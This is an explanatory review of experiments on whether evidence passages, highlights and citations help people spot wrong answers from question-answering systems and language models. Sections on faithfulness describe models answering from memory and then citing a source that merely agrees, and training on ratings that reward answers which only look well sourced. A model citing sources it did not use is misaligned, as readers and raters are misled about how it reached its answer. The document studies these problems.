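# Evidence Passages, Highlights and Citations as Aids for Catching Wrong AI Answers

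## Checking an AI answer against the evidence shown with it

Question-answering systems, such as search engines and chatbots, often show part of the material behind an answer. This may be a paragraph from an encyclopedia, a few highlighted words in a text, or a numbered link to a web page. Because the systems make mistakes and people mostly ask questions whose answers they do not know, designers add these aids so that people can compare an answer with a source. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tested whether this helps people catch more errors. They have found that evidence sometimes exposes a wrong answer and sometimes makes it easier to believe.

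In an invented example, someone asks a system when the lighthouse at Harwick opened to visitors, and the system answers 1911. The answer is wrong because 1911 is the year builders finished the lighthouse. It opened to visitors in 1974.

If the screen shows only "1911", the person has nothing to compare it with. They will notice the mistake only if they already know the lighthouse's history or look it up.

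The system could add an **evidence passage**, which is text taken word for word from a source and shown with the answer: "Builders completed the lighthouse in 1911. The navy used it until 1968, and in 1974 the town opened it to visitors." The person now has all the information they need on the screen, but they still have to read to the end and notice that 1911 is the year the lighthouse was completed.

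The same passage could carry **highlights**, which visually mark the words that the system presents as relevant. Systems also highlight words in the question or in the answer itself. Suppose the system colours "completed the lighthouse in 1911". The person would look first at the year, which matches the answer, and would have to read past the coloured words to find the ones that show the answer is wrong. If the system had coloured "in 1974 the town opened it to visitors" instead, the mistake would be easy to notice.

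The system may instead write a full sentence, "The lighthouse opened to visitors in 1911", followed by a numbered link. That link is a **citation**, a pointer from part of an answer to a source that the reader must open to see. The reader has to decide that the source is worth opening, find the right lines, and then make the same comparison as before. A **cited answer** is one that a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) writes with citations or quotations attached to its statements.

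The last three displays all lead to the same two sentences about the lighthouse. They differ in **checking effort**, the time and work a person spends comparing an answer with its evidence.

Systems can also show material they generate themselves. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe a fact-checking assistant they built at Google DeepMind, which shows most of the types of material a designer could choose from. For each sentence under review, it finds web pages and selects quotations from them. It then writes out its reasoning as an **explanation**, which is text the AI produces to justify itself rather than text it extracts from a source. It also gives a **verdict**, its judgment of whether the claim is right or wrong, and a confidence score. To get the score, Jain and colleagues ran the assistant 50 times on the same sentence and took the share of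 usable runs that agreed with the most common rating. Such a score is **calibrated confidence** if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 70 in every 100 answers marked "70%" are correct.

### Four outcomes

In most of these experiments, the person ends by accepting or rejecting the answer. In a typical example, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, each crowd worker saw a system's answers to 40 questions, half of them answered wrongly, and accepted or rejected each answer. Accepting a right answer earned 15 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 15 cents, and rejecting either earned nothing. Whatever the payment, there are four possible outcomes, since the person can accept or reject a right answer and accept or reject a wrong one.

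| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI answer is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| **The AI answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Error detected |

**Error detection** is the share of wrong answers that people reject, so it concerns only the bottom row. González and colleagues use "error-detectability" more broadly, for the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which involves both rows. **Overreliance** means accepting wrong AI output, and **underreliance** means rejecting or ignoring right output. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these behaviors from trust, which is a state of mind. A person in a hurry may act on an answer they only half believe, so a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a count of what people accepted.

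The simplest summary of such an experiment is the share of correct decisions, but it can hide large differences in how people judge answers. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge the same ten AI answers, seven right and three wrong. Ana accepts all ten. Ben rejects every answer that looks doubtful, which means all three wrong ones and three of the right ones. Both make seven correct decisions, although Ana catches none of the wrong answers and Ben catches all of them.

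| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 7) | 7 | 4 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 3) | 0 | 3 |
| Correct decisions (of 10) | 7 | 7 |

Ana and Ben both score 70%. Ana catches no errors, so she does no better than the system would alone. Ben catches every error but rejects three of the seven correct answers. Ana is the more dangerous of the two if the questions concern drug doses, while Ben is mostly wasting his time if they concern film trivia. A designer who sees only "70%" for each of two displays cannot tell which kind of user each display produces. Later studies report the separate figures more often, though still unevenly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on human decisions with AI help, chosen because they went beyond accuracy or agreement alone. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 overreliance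 and eight underreliance.

Even the separate figures don't establish that the AI caused an error, because a person who accepts a wrong answer may already have believed it. Raees and Papangelis describe two ways of counting this case. The older convention counts every accepted error as overreliance. A newer one, proposed by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, counts only cases where the person's own first answer differed from the AI's, which excludes shared mistakes. This requires a record of the first answer, which 20 of the 22 experiments collected before showing the AI's advice. However, Jain and colleagues point out that making people commit to an answer beforehand can itself reduce overreliance. The method also doesn't suit questions for which people have no first answer, such as one about an unfamiliar lighthouse. The natural comparison there is with a group who do the same task without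 the AI.

### Where the evidence comes from

Many of the earlier experiments used open-domain question answering, in which a system answers short factual questions from a large collection of documents. Systems from roughly 2017 to 2021 usually did this in two steps. A retriever searched the collection for promising texts, and a component called the reader picked the answer out of them.

*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) describes DrQA, a system built at Stanford and Facebook that shows how the steps work. Its retriever compares the words and word pairs in the question with those in more than five million Wikipedia articles, giving rare words more weight, and returns five articles. Its reader, a neural network, scores every word in those articles as a possible first or last word of the answer, then outputs the short stretch of text, or span,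 with the best combined score. Asked how many provinces the Ottoman Empire contained in the 17th century, a system of this kind should find the paragraph that mentions 32 provinces and extract "32".

The system that González and colleagues used came three years later and kept the same division of labour with a different search. It cuts Wikipedia into passages of 100 words or so, turns the question *q* and each passage *p* into lists of numbers, E_Q(*q*) and E_P(*p*), and ranks passages by the dot product of the two lists:

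sim(*q*, *p*) = E_Q(*q*) · E_P(*p*)

Training raises this number for passages that answer the question, even if they share few words with it. Producing the evidence takes no extra work, because the system already has the passage that contained the winning span.

Retrieval and extraction can each fail. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the five retrieved articles contained the right answer for between 70% and 86% of questions, depending on the question set. For the rest, the system still extracted the best-scoring span. A system can also pick the wrong words from the right passage. One question in the study by González and colleagues asked how many teams play in baseball's National League. The system answered 30, but its Wikipedia passage gives 30 as the total for the two major leagues and, a few words later, the right answer of 15 for each league. An extracted answer always appears in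 its passage, so finding it there doesn't show that it is right. The person has to check that it answers the question.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component fetches pages and the model writes an answer in its own words with those pages as input, usually under an instruction to cite them. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on text generation with evidence. Among the approaches that draw on outside sources, 58% retrieve first and then write, 18% write first and look for sources afterwards, and 4% search as needed while writing. In the remaining 20%, the user supplies the documents.

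The survey also reports that 62% of the papers use numbered citations in the running text. The citations point to a whole document in 43% of them, a paragraph in 40%, and a single sentence in 12%. A reader who follows a link to a whole document has to find the relevant lines without help, which wasn't necessary when the display was one short passage under a one-word answer. Cited answers are also longer, and a single answer may contain both right and wrong statements, so readers can no longer simply accept or reject it as a whole.

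### Truth, support and use

People who ask whether a cited answer is "grounded" may be asking whether the statement is true, whether the source supports it, or whether the system used that source to produce it. For the lighthouse, the three questions are whether visitors first entered in 1911, whether the linked page gives that year, and whether the system took the year from that page.

A source **supports** a statement if, according to the source read in context, the statement is true. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned this into a test for human judges, who put "According to" and the source in front of the statement and ask whether an ordinary listener would agree. In their example, the source gives the Beatles guitarist George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo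 album, November 1968. The system's statement is "he was 25 years old". The judge first has to work out from the conversation that this means Harrison was 25 when the album came out. The source doesn't give that age, but it follows from the two dates, so the statement passes.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of the test and treat the quality of the source as a separate matter. Suppose a tourist website misprints the year the lighthouse opened to visitors as 1947 instead of 1974, and the system repeats the error with a link to the page. The page fully supports the false answer, so a person who reads it carefully will accept the error, and highlighting the passage won't prevent that. The system can also give the correct year, 1974, but link to a page about the tower's architecture that doesn't mention visitors.

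It is harder to tell whether the system used the source, because a language model also holds facts from its training, known as its parametric memory. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have answered from memory and then attached a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. The reader sees the same answer and citation in both cases. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

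Researchers tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 2024 model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four words, pasted it without context into another document, and asked the question again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if that document had been picked at random, and in 57% if it was on the topic but had not been cited before. The 57% has since become the headline figure. It measures how often one model cited a document containing a planted phrase under the conditions most favourable to that error, not the share of the model's ordinary citations that are false.

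Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a more direct test on six small open models. They found a year or other number that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They classified an answer as following the passages if it now gave the false value, and as coming from memory if it kept the original. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from memory. In the four models with three billion parameters or more, these answers carried citations about as often as the others did. The share classified as memory depended on how far the false value was from the original. For one model it was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off, so some of these answers may have kept the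 original date because the false one was implausible. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much bigger commercial systems of 2026.

Abbas and colleagues conclude that checking for support cannot reveal such cases, since a model that answers from memory picks a source that agrees with it. The argument is sound for ordinary use, but their measurement is weaker evidence for it than it looks. After the edit, the cited passages no longer contained the remembered value, and the automatic checkers they tried still did no better than chance. The checkers missed a contradiction on the page that a careful human reader might well have noticed. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) goes further and argues that researchers cannot settle whether a model used a source from inputs and outputs alone, and have to examine the model's internal computation.

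Whether the system actually used the cited page usually matters less to the reader than whether the statement is true and the page supports it. If the page is reliable and does support the statement, the statement has good backing however the system arrived at it. Use matters more to a reader who doesn't open the link and takes its presence as a sign that the system looked the answer up. It also matters where sources disagree, because a system that starts with an answer and then finds a page to match will pass over the pages that contradict it.

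### Why supervisors of AI systems care

Developers train language models partly by having people rate or compare answers, then moving the model towards the answers people rate highly. Jain and colleagues point out that this method depends on the raters being right, and that unreliable ratings can reward answers that merely look good. Ana's ratings give the seven right answers and the three wrong ones the same mark, so training on them would not favour right answers. Ben's ratings are also 70% accurate, but they favour right answers over wrong ones, so a developer could learn something from them.

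Real raters fall somewhere between the two. Jain and colleagues asked 475 people to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, using their own online research and no AI help. The individual ratings agreed with those of high-quality raters 75.1% of the time. A developer who wants better ratings can give the raters evidence, but must then choose which evidence to show and how, as a search engine designer does. The developer's choice also affects future answers. If a display leads raters to approve wrong answers that come with impressive sources, training will produce more of them.

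## Showing the passage an answer came from

A designer who shows people the source of an answer has to choose how much of it to show. One sentence is quick to read but may leave out the words that expose a mistake. A paragraph is more likely to include those words, but people may stop before they reach them. The best length may also depend on whether people read the text or hear it, and on how much they know about the subject. Three experiments published between 2019 and 2022 tested these choices. Their question-answering systems were far weaker than the language models of 2026, so the results are a better guide to how people use a passage than to how often current systems go wrong.

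### A computer teammate in quiz-bowl

Quiz-bowl is a trivia game that thousands of students around the world play each year. Players receive each question one word at a time, with several clues to the same answer ordered from hardest to easiest, and can buzz at any word to answer. A right answer wins the question and earns ten points, while interrupting with a wrong answer loses five. Players who wait get easier clues but may lose the question to an opponent. With this scoring, a guess gains points on average if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

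Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, gave each player a computer teammate that suggested answers and left the buzzing to the human. The teammate was the guessing part of Qanta, an existing quiz-bowl program that relies on a text search engine. After every four words, it compared the question so far with Wikipedia pages and old quiz-bowl questions, giving distinctive words more weight, and suggested the answer attached to the best match. Simple programs of this kind had beaten top trivia players. The simplicity also helped the experiment because the matching words and documents are what produced the guess, whereas any account of why a neural network gave an answer is an approximation.

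The screen could show three aids, and the researchers could switch each one on or off:

- The guess list gave the computer's ten best guesses with their scores. For a question about a river, it might put the Congo River first with 0.1987 and the Zambezi second with 0.1121. These are raw match scores and not probabilities, so a player had to judge the computer's certainty from the gap between them.
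- The evidence panel, below the question, showed short snippets from the documents that best matched the top guess.
- The highlights marked the words in the question that had also counted towards the match. If the evidence panel was on, the same words lit up there too.

Each of the three aids could be on or off, giving eight combinations, including one with no help. The program picked a combination at random for each question, balancing the draws so that each player would see every combination about equally often. Quiz-bowl players differ greatly in skill, so it matters that this design mainly compares each player with themselves.

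Feng and Boyd-Graber collected 160 questions that the quiz-bowl community had not seen. They recruited 40 experts through an online quiz-bowl forum and 40 novices through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. After they removed players who had answered very few questions, 30 experts with 1,983 answers and 30 novices with 600 remained. The experts played against each other, as in a real match, and opponents could have different aids for the same question. The novices played alone.

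To isolate the effect of the aids, the researchers fitted a linear model that predicts whether an answer is right, based on the player, the question, when the player buzzed, the combination of aids on the screen and, for experts, the strength of the competition. The weight on each combination is an estimate of how much it helps when the other inputs stay the same.

Of the three aids, highlights helped the experts most and evidence snippets helped the novices most. Experts gained more from having both at once than the sum of the two separate gains. Novices didn't, and they gained less from the guess list and the evidence together than the sum of the gains from each. Feng and Boyd-Graber suspect that novices had too much to look at, and that experienced players know when they can look away from the question. Players have to do that to read a snippet, while the question keeps advancing, but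 not to see highlights in the question.

The aids also changed when people buzzed. Without any aid, novices buzzed much later than experts. With aids, they buzzed at about the same point in the question as experts but were still less accurate. Experts didn't become significantly more aggressive, yet they gave more right answers early in the question. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much and couldn't tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. That is plausible, but novices may also have buzzed early to get through the task sooner, accepting suggestions they didn't strongly believe. They had no opponent, so buzzing early earned them no extra points.

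The evidence helped on one question and failed on another. The first asked for an essay that inspired Martin Luther King and Gandhi, and whose author had refused to pay a poll tax in support of the Mexican-American War. The computer guessed *Civil Disobedience*, and its snippet said that Henry David Thoreau spent a night in jail for refusing to pay six years of overdue poll tax because he opposed the war. The highlights marked "refused", "poll tax" and "Mexican-American War" in both the question and the snippet. Twelve experts answered, and eight got it right. The three who had the evidence all answered correctly before the question was half over, while the earliest right answer without it came 72% of the way through.

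The other question asked for a man whose book first appeared with a preface by Andreas Osiander, titled *Ad Lectorem*. The computer correctly guessed Copernicus and showed a snippet saying that the *Ad Lectorem* preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him". This supports the guess, since the question attributes the preface to Osiander. But three experts rejected the guess and gave different answers, all before the halfway point. Feng and Boyd-Graber blame the word "not", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean that Copernicus was the wrong answer. These are only a few players on one question, but they show that evidence for a right answer can also cause underreliance if its wording puts people off.

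The experiment measured whether players answered correctly, not whether they caught the program's errors. A player who answers correctly may have caught a wrong guess, followed a right one, or already known the answer. González and colleagues, who studied the same problem a year later, also objected that the quiz-bowl program was considerably more accurate than the people using it, so a player could improve just by following its guesses. Feng and Boyd-Graber acknowledge that they couldn't tell how much of any improvement came from the player using the aid, and suggest that an eye tracker would help. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether any of the aids helps people reject a wrong answer, though it is good evidence that the most useful aid differs between groups.

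### Reading the evidence or hearing it

*Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2021; first circulated as a preprint in 2020) measured the rejections directly. The questions were real Google searches, and the answers came from a retrieval system that was among the best of its day. Crowd workers accepted or rejected each answer for stakes of 15 cents. Half the answers were wrong, so a worker who accepted everything would score 50%. The researchers also removed questions where the passage failed to support a right answer, so the percentages describe this set of questions rather than everyday use.

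The researchers hired 525 workers and divided them into seven groups of 75. Five groups listened to a synthetic voice and two read from a screen. One question was how many seasons the television series *Marco Polo* has. The first group heard only that the answer was two. The second also heard that the system was 41% confident, a figure the researchers had calibrated. The sentence groups got the confidence, the title of the Wikipedia article, and the sentence containing the answer, which stated that Netflix had cancelled the series after two seasons. The paragraph groups got the whole passage, which also covered the show's financial losses, its cast and its origins at another network.

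The seventh group heard a summary that the researchers wrote by hand to stand in for text a better model might generate. It was as long as the single sentence but added a fact from elsewhere in the passage. For *Marco Polo*, it mentioned both the cancellation and the 200 million dollar loss that led to it.

| What the group got | Correct decisions | Median time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken answer only | 57.2% | 10.2 seconds |
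| Spoken answer and confidence | 68.1% | 9.4 seconds |
| The same with a spoken summary | 71.3% | 24.4 seconds |
| The same with a spoken paragraph | 70.4% | 44.9 seconds |
| The same with a spoken sentence | 75.6% | 24.3 seconds |
| Written answer, confidence and sentence | 74.7% | 10.4 seconds |
| Written answer, confidence and paragraph | 77.6% | 16.1 seconds |

With the bare answer, people did only a little better than chance. Adding just a confidence figure improved their performance by 11 points, and a spoken sentence of evidence improved on the confidence figure by a further 7.5 points. A spoken paragraph containing that same sentence did not reliably improve on the confidence figure (p = 0.9).

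The written paragraph did best of all. González and colleagues present this as a result in favour of longer evidence for readers, but their test doesn't establish it. The written paragraph beat the written sentence by 2.9 points, with a reported p < 0.4, so the two may be equally good. The evidence is stronger that reading the paragraph helped more than hearing it, with 77.6% correct decisions on the screen and 70.4% by voice (p < 0.01). For a single sentence, the medium made almost no difference.

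The group that heard the confidence alone accepted 40% of wrong answers. This fell to 34% with a spoken sentence, 32% with a written sentence and 30% with a written paragraph. The spoken paragraph and the spoken summary brought no significant reduction. Every form of evidence, including these two, made people more likely to accept right answers. Since half the answers were right, the published figures imply that acceptance of right answers rose from roughly 76% with confidence alone to roughly 85% with a written paragraph. About half of the benefit of the written paragraph, the best display, therefore came from people accepting more right answers.

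No group read an answer with only a confidence figure on the screen, so the fall from 40% to 30% mixes the effect of the paragraph with the effect of reading instead of listening. The comparisons among the spoken groups don't have this problem, and they show a smaller fall, from 40% to 34%, for a single sentence.

Listening is harder partly because listeners can't skim. Readers can stop at the relevant line or go back to it, while listeners have to take the words in order and remember them. The paragraphs took 30 to 40 seconds to read aloud, and letting workers replay the audio as often as they liked didn't make up for the difference. Length isn't the whole explanation, because the summary was as short as the sentence and people still did worse with it (71.3% against 75.6%). González and colleagues attribute this to the summary packing more facts into the same time. They had predicted that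 the summary would beat confidence alone, according to the preprint, or the sentence, according to the published paper. The data supported neither prediction.

Workers' ratings reflected large differences between groups but not small ones. Over 85% of those who read the paragraph thought its length was right, against 30% of those who heard it. But in every group given confidence information or evidence, at least 80% said the responses had helped them, although these groups' accuracy ranged from 68% to 78%. Half of those who heard only the answer also found it helpful.

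### Why wrong answers got past the evidence

Even with a written paragraph, people accepted three wrong answers in ten. Many of these errors occurred on the same questions. According to the published paper, 30% of the questions often misled people. According to the preprint, most errors in each group fell on about 50 of the 120 questions, and about 40 of those were the same across groups. Some wrong answers came with convincing evidence. If careless workers had been the main cause, the mistakes would have been spread more evenly across the questions.

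One researcher sorted these cases by cause. In the largest category, 60–65% of the errors, the passage made the answer plausible without confirming it. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system answered Saint Anthony of Padua with 37% confidence and added a sentence on his birth name and his life as a Portuguese priest and Franciscan friar. The right answer was Saint William of Perth. The sentence about Anthony may be entirely true, and it shows that he is the sort of person the question is about, but it doesn't mention adoptive parents. To catch the mistake, a person has to notice that omission, and nothing on the screen points to it.

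Another 30–35% of the errors came from words that the question and the passage shared. The passage behind the wrong answer about baseball's National League read "A total of 30 teams play in the National League" and then named the American League. A reader who stops before the American League is mentioned sees a sentence that closely matches the question and contains the system's answer. The system's confidence was 60%, which was also misleading. González and colleagues point out that the model and the people made the same mistake. This is a general weakness of evidence from the system that gave the answer, because if a program chooses a passage for its resemblance to the question, the passage is likely to convince a reader for the same reason.

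The preprint also attributes 3–5% of the errors to a third cause, prior belief, which the published version leaves out. Its example is the question "Where is the longest bone in the body found?" The system answered "femur" with 17% confidence and showed a sentence defining the femur as the thigh bone. The preprint doesn't explain exactly what went wrong. Presumably people accepted the answer because they knew that the femur is the longest bone, although the question asked where the bone is. Both the low confidence and the wording of the question should have made them hesitate.

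These causes limit how much a longer passage can help. In the baseball example, the displayed sentence already contained the right number, and people needed to read it to the end. In the saint example, a whole paragraph on Anthony's life would have helped only readers who noticed that it never mentioned adoptive parents. The right evidence was on a page the system hadn't chosen.

### Counts that come from many passages

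Some answers don't come from a single passage. *Answering Count Questions with Structured Answers from Text* (Ghosh, Razniewski and Weikum, 2022) looks at questions such as how many songs John Lennon wrote for the Beatles. Web pages disagree about the number because some count only songs he wrote alone, some include songs he wrote with Paul McCartney, and some count everything the band recorded. At the time, Google's top result gave "more than 150" or "almost 200", depending on how one phrased a similar question.

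Their program, CoQEx, extracts a number from each of many search results and combines them. It can take a weighted median, which is the middle value after giving more weight to the numbers that the program is more confident about. Suppose five pages give 150, 160, 180, 180 and 210 songs, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. The confidences total 2.8. If we add them up starting from the lowest number of songs, we pass half the total, 1.4, at 160, so the program answers 160. Since this answer is a compromise among several pages, a single snippet may not be enough to justify it, so CoQEx can also show related counts with their descriptions, such as "27 major regional languages" next to an answer of 700 languages for Indonesia, and named examples of the things it has counted.

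To test these forms of evidence, the researchers took five questions the program had answered correctly and five it had answered wrongly. They asked 500 people to judge the counts, with different kinds of evidence shown. The paper's measure, "precision", appears to be the share of judgments that were right.

| Shown with the count | Right counts judged correctly | Wrong counts judged correctly | Overall |
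|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 28% | 55% |
| Named examples | 63% | 45% | 56% |
| Related counts | 78% | 40% | 63% |
| Text snippet | 75% | 53% | 66% |
| All three | 88% | 45% | 71% |

People who saw only a count rejected 28% of the wrong ones. Adding a text snippet nearly doubled that rate without making people more suspicious of correct counts. This agrees with the finding by González and colleagues that a short piece of source text helps people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

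Named examples, by contrast, led people to reject more of the wrong counts but also more of the right ones, so the overall figure hardly moved. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that every kind of evidence had a positive effect overall. The examples were often poor, which may have led people to doubt even correct counts. In the program's own evaluation, only 37% of questions had even one relevant name among the top ten. When asked about Lennon's songs, the program gave "John Lennon's" and "Beatles" as its first two examples.

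The combination of all three had the best overall score, but people rejected fewer wrong counts with it than with the snippet alone (45% against 53%). More evidence seems to have made every count more believable, including the wrong ones. The combination should still give more correct judgments in total as long as more than about 38% of the counts are right. If accepting a wrong count does much more harm than rejecting a right one, the snippet alone may be the better choice.

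These numbers are fairly weak evidence, because the experiment used only ten questions and the paper reports no test of whether the differences could be chance. The overall figures also don't match the description of the experiment. With five right and five wrong counts, all judged equally often, each overall figure should be the average of the figures for right and wrong counts, but all five are higher. They fit a mix of about 60% right counts and 40% wrong ones, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

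In a separate survey of 120 people, 73% preferred a page with named examples to one with a bare count, while 50% preferred a page with related counts to the bare count. Yet related counts improved people's judgments by eight points, and named examples improved them by one. People's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them, as were the helpfulness ratings in the spoken experiment.

### Choosing the length, the medium and the audience

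In the study by González and colleagues, people who read the evidence got most of the measured benefit from a single sentence. Reading a paragraph instead took them about six seconds longer per question, roughly 50% more time, and may not have helped them any more. This favours the sentence when people have many low-stakes answers to check. When missing an error would be serious, the chance of catching it is worth six more seconds, and readers didn't mind the paragraph's length. Of those who read the paragraph and left a usable comment, 40% wanted the key facts highlighted, but this was a small group, as all seven groups together left only 175 usable comments.

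A designer can also let readers decide how much evidence to read. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed set of sentences with a list that people read one sentence at a time until they felt able to decide. The language model GPT-4o ordered the list, choosing at each step the sentence that added most to those already there, which matters for claims that need several facts. For example, to see that the claim that the album *Telos* was by a band from New York City is false, a reader needs to learn from one sentence that the band was Forevermore and from another that Forevermore formed in Indianapolis.

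People reached the right verdict on 94% of claims with the ordered list and 74% with the fixed set, and they read fewer sentences with the list (2.48 on average, against 3.85). Wrong verdicts were rare, at 1% with the list and 3% with the fixed set. Nearly all the difference came from claims that people couldn't decide, which made up 5% with the list and 23% with the fixed set. The fixed set often lacked a sentence they needed, while people with the list could read on. So the list's advantage came more from letting people get more text when they wanted it than from how much was on the screen.

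This was a small study, with five unpaid computer science students judging 100 claims. The researchers had also left out every claim for which the available text didn't contain enough evidence, so participants could always settle a claim by reading further. In the Saint Anthony of Padua example, reading further might not have been enough. The study does suggest an easy change that could help in such cases, which is to let people answer "can't decide". Its participants had that option, while the workers in the 2021 experiment could only accept or reject. A person who isn't sure what to make of the passage about Saint Anthony might choose it. None of the three earlier experiments tested whether adding the option helps.

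For voice assistants the results are clearer. A single sentence taken directly from the source worked better than both the paragraph and the denser summary, and 78% of the usable comments on the spoken paragraph asked for something shorter. González and colleagues suggest that a system could start with a short piece of evidence and give more on request. They also warn against using screen tests to choose how a voice product presents evidence. In their own data, this would have led a designer to pick the paragraph, with which listeners did worst.

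It is harder to say how the choice should depend on the audience. The quiz-bowl results suggest that people who know the subject can use a light cue, such as a few highlighted words, because they can supply the rest from memory, while people who don't know it need the passage itself. But the groups also differed in other ways. The experts were volunteers who loved the game, played against opponents and answered 66 questions each on average, while the novices were paid workers who played alone and answered 20. These differences may partly explain why different aids helped each group most. The highlights also marked only words that the question shared with a document, so the result may not apply to highlights that a language model chooses.

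Most people who ask a search engine or chatbot a factual question are closer to the novices, since they ask because they don't know. But unlike the crowd workers, they chose the question, have a reason to want the right answer, and can look it up elsewhere if the passage leaves them unsure. The González preprint lists all of these differences as limits of its design. In the experiment, participants could reject an answer without penalty and were then done with the question. At home, a person who rejects an answer still has to find the right one, which makes it more tempting to accept an answer that comes with a plausible passage.

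## Evidence for readers who already have the text

In the experiments on open-domain answering, people could see only a retrieved sentence from the article behind the answer. But many people who check an AI answer already have the text, such as a student asking about a chapter or a lawyer asking about a contract. For them, a quotation or a highlighted line adds no facts and can only save some searching. Whether that helps them catch a wrong answer may depend on how much of the text they can read. Researchers have run experiments with short paragraphs that readers saw in full, stories too long to read in the time allowed, and stories that readers never saw.

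### Short texts on the screen

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave crowd workers 20 multiple-choice questions from the Law School Admission Test, an American entrance exam, with suggestions from RoBERTa, a language model they had trained further on similar exam questions. The questions call for careful reasoning but no legal knowledge, and the reader can work out which of the four options is right from the question itself.

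The model got 65% of the questions right, and people working alone had scored 67% in a pilot. The researchers wanted this match so that workers who copied the model would do no better than they could alone. They list eight earlier experiments, including the quiz-bowl one, in which the AI was more accurate than the people it advised.

Each worker saw one of five displays, with about 100 workers per display. One group got no help, and another got the AI's answer and its confidence. The other three groups also got written justifications. One of these groups saw a justification for only the AI's answer, another also saw one for its second choice, and the last saw the second justification only when the AI's confidence was low.

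Bansal and colleagues found no program that could write reasonable justifications, so they wrote them by hand. For the right option, they shortened the explanation in an exam-preparation book to at most two sentences. For each wrong option, they invented a supporting argument in the same style. Workers who got a wrong suggestion therefore also read a competent person's argument for it. These arguments are explanations rather than evidence passages.

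The study also included two easier tasks, in which people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative. Here the aid was highlighting in the review itself. Some highlights came from a program that estimated which words had most influenced the model, and others from a researcher who picked a convincing phrase for each side.

On the exam questions, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were about 20% more accurate than people without help. Adding justifications did not significantly improve accuracy further (p = 0.64 for the display that justified only the AI's answer). On the beer reviews, people scored 82% without help, 89% with confidence alone and 88% with added highlights, while the AI alone scored 84%.

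These averages combine two opposite effects. For the exam questions and the beer reviews, justifying the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Readers became more willing to accept the AI's answer in both cases. The two changes nearly cancelled out because the AI was wrong fairly often. With a more accurate AI, the same aid could raise the average score without helping anyone catch errors.

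Only 2% of the exam workers whose comments the researchers analysed described using the justifications to check the AI's reasoning. Bansal and colleagues suggest that checking took too much effort on this task, since the questions were already hard and the justifications added more to read. Still, 66% of those who saw justifications for the top two answers said the AI's help was useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

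The result seems to conflict with the finding by González and colleagues that a sentence from Wikipedia helped people more than calibrated confidence did. They had predicted that gain because the sentence would "provide additional context to help validate predicted answers". The explanation may be that evidence helps when it gives readers something new. Exam takers already had the whole question, while people who asked about a television series had only the answer. However, the experiments also differed in that one tested reasoning with handwritten arguments and the other tested facts with extracted text.

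### Supporting sentences for multi-step questions

Some questions need facts from two places. Suppose someone asks which county has a lighthouse that opened to visitors in 1974, and a system answers "Eastmoor". To check this, the person needs one sentence saying that the Harwick lighthouse opened to visitors in 1974 and another saying that Harwick is in Eastmoor. If the system shows only the sentence about the lighthouse, the person can't tell from that sentence whether the county is right.

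Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough!*, studied this problem with HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two Wikipedia articles. A system receives the opening paragraphs of ten articles, eight of them irrelevant, and must answer the question and pick the sentences that support its answer. In an existing system, the researchers found answers that appeared nowhere in the chosen sentences, and chosen sentences unrelated to the answer.

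In the original system, 11.6% of answers lay outside the sentences it had chosen. Adding a training penalty that ties the answer to those sentences reduced this to 6.9%. A model that picks its sentences first and discards everything else before it answers reduced it to 1.5%.

Forty people then judged 25 answers each. Each person saw either one system's output or the correct answers with sentences chosen by human annotators. No participant saw the ten paragraphs, and the researchers dropped answers that a participant already knew. Compared with the original system, the share of correct judgments rose by 10.8% with the penalty and 9.2% with the discarding model. People also accepted wrong answers less often, with drops of 6.4% and 9.3%, respectively.

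Since participants couldn't see the articles, the sentences were their only way to check an answer, and sentences more closely tied to the answer helped more. That fits the idea about new information, but the test is weak. Each of the four groups had only about ten people. The systems also gave different answers to the same questions, so some groups may have had easier mistakes to spot. Every group saw some sentences, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done with the answer alone.

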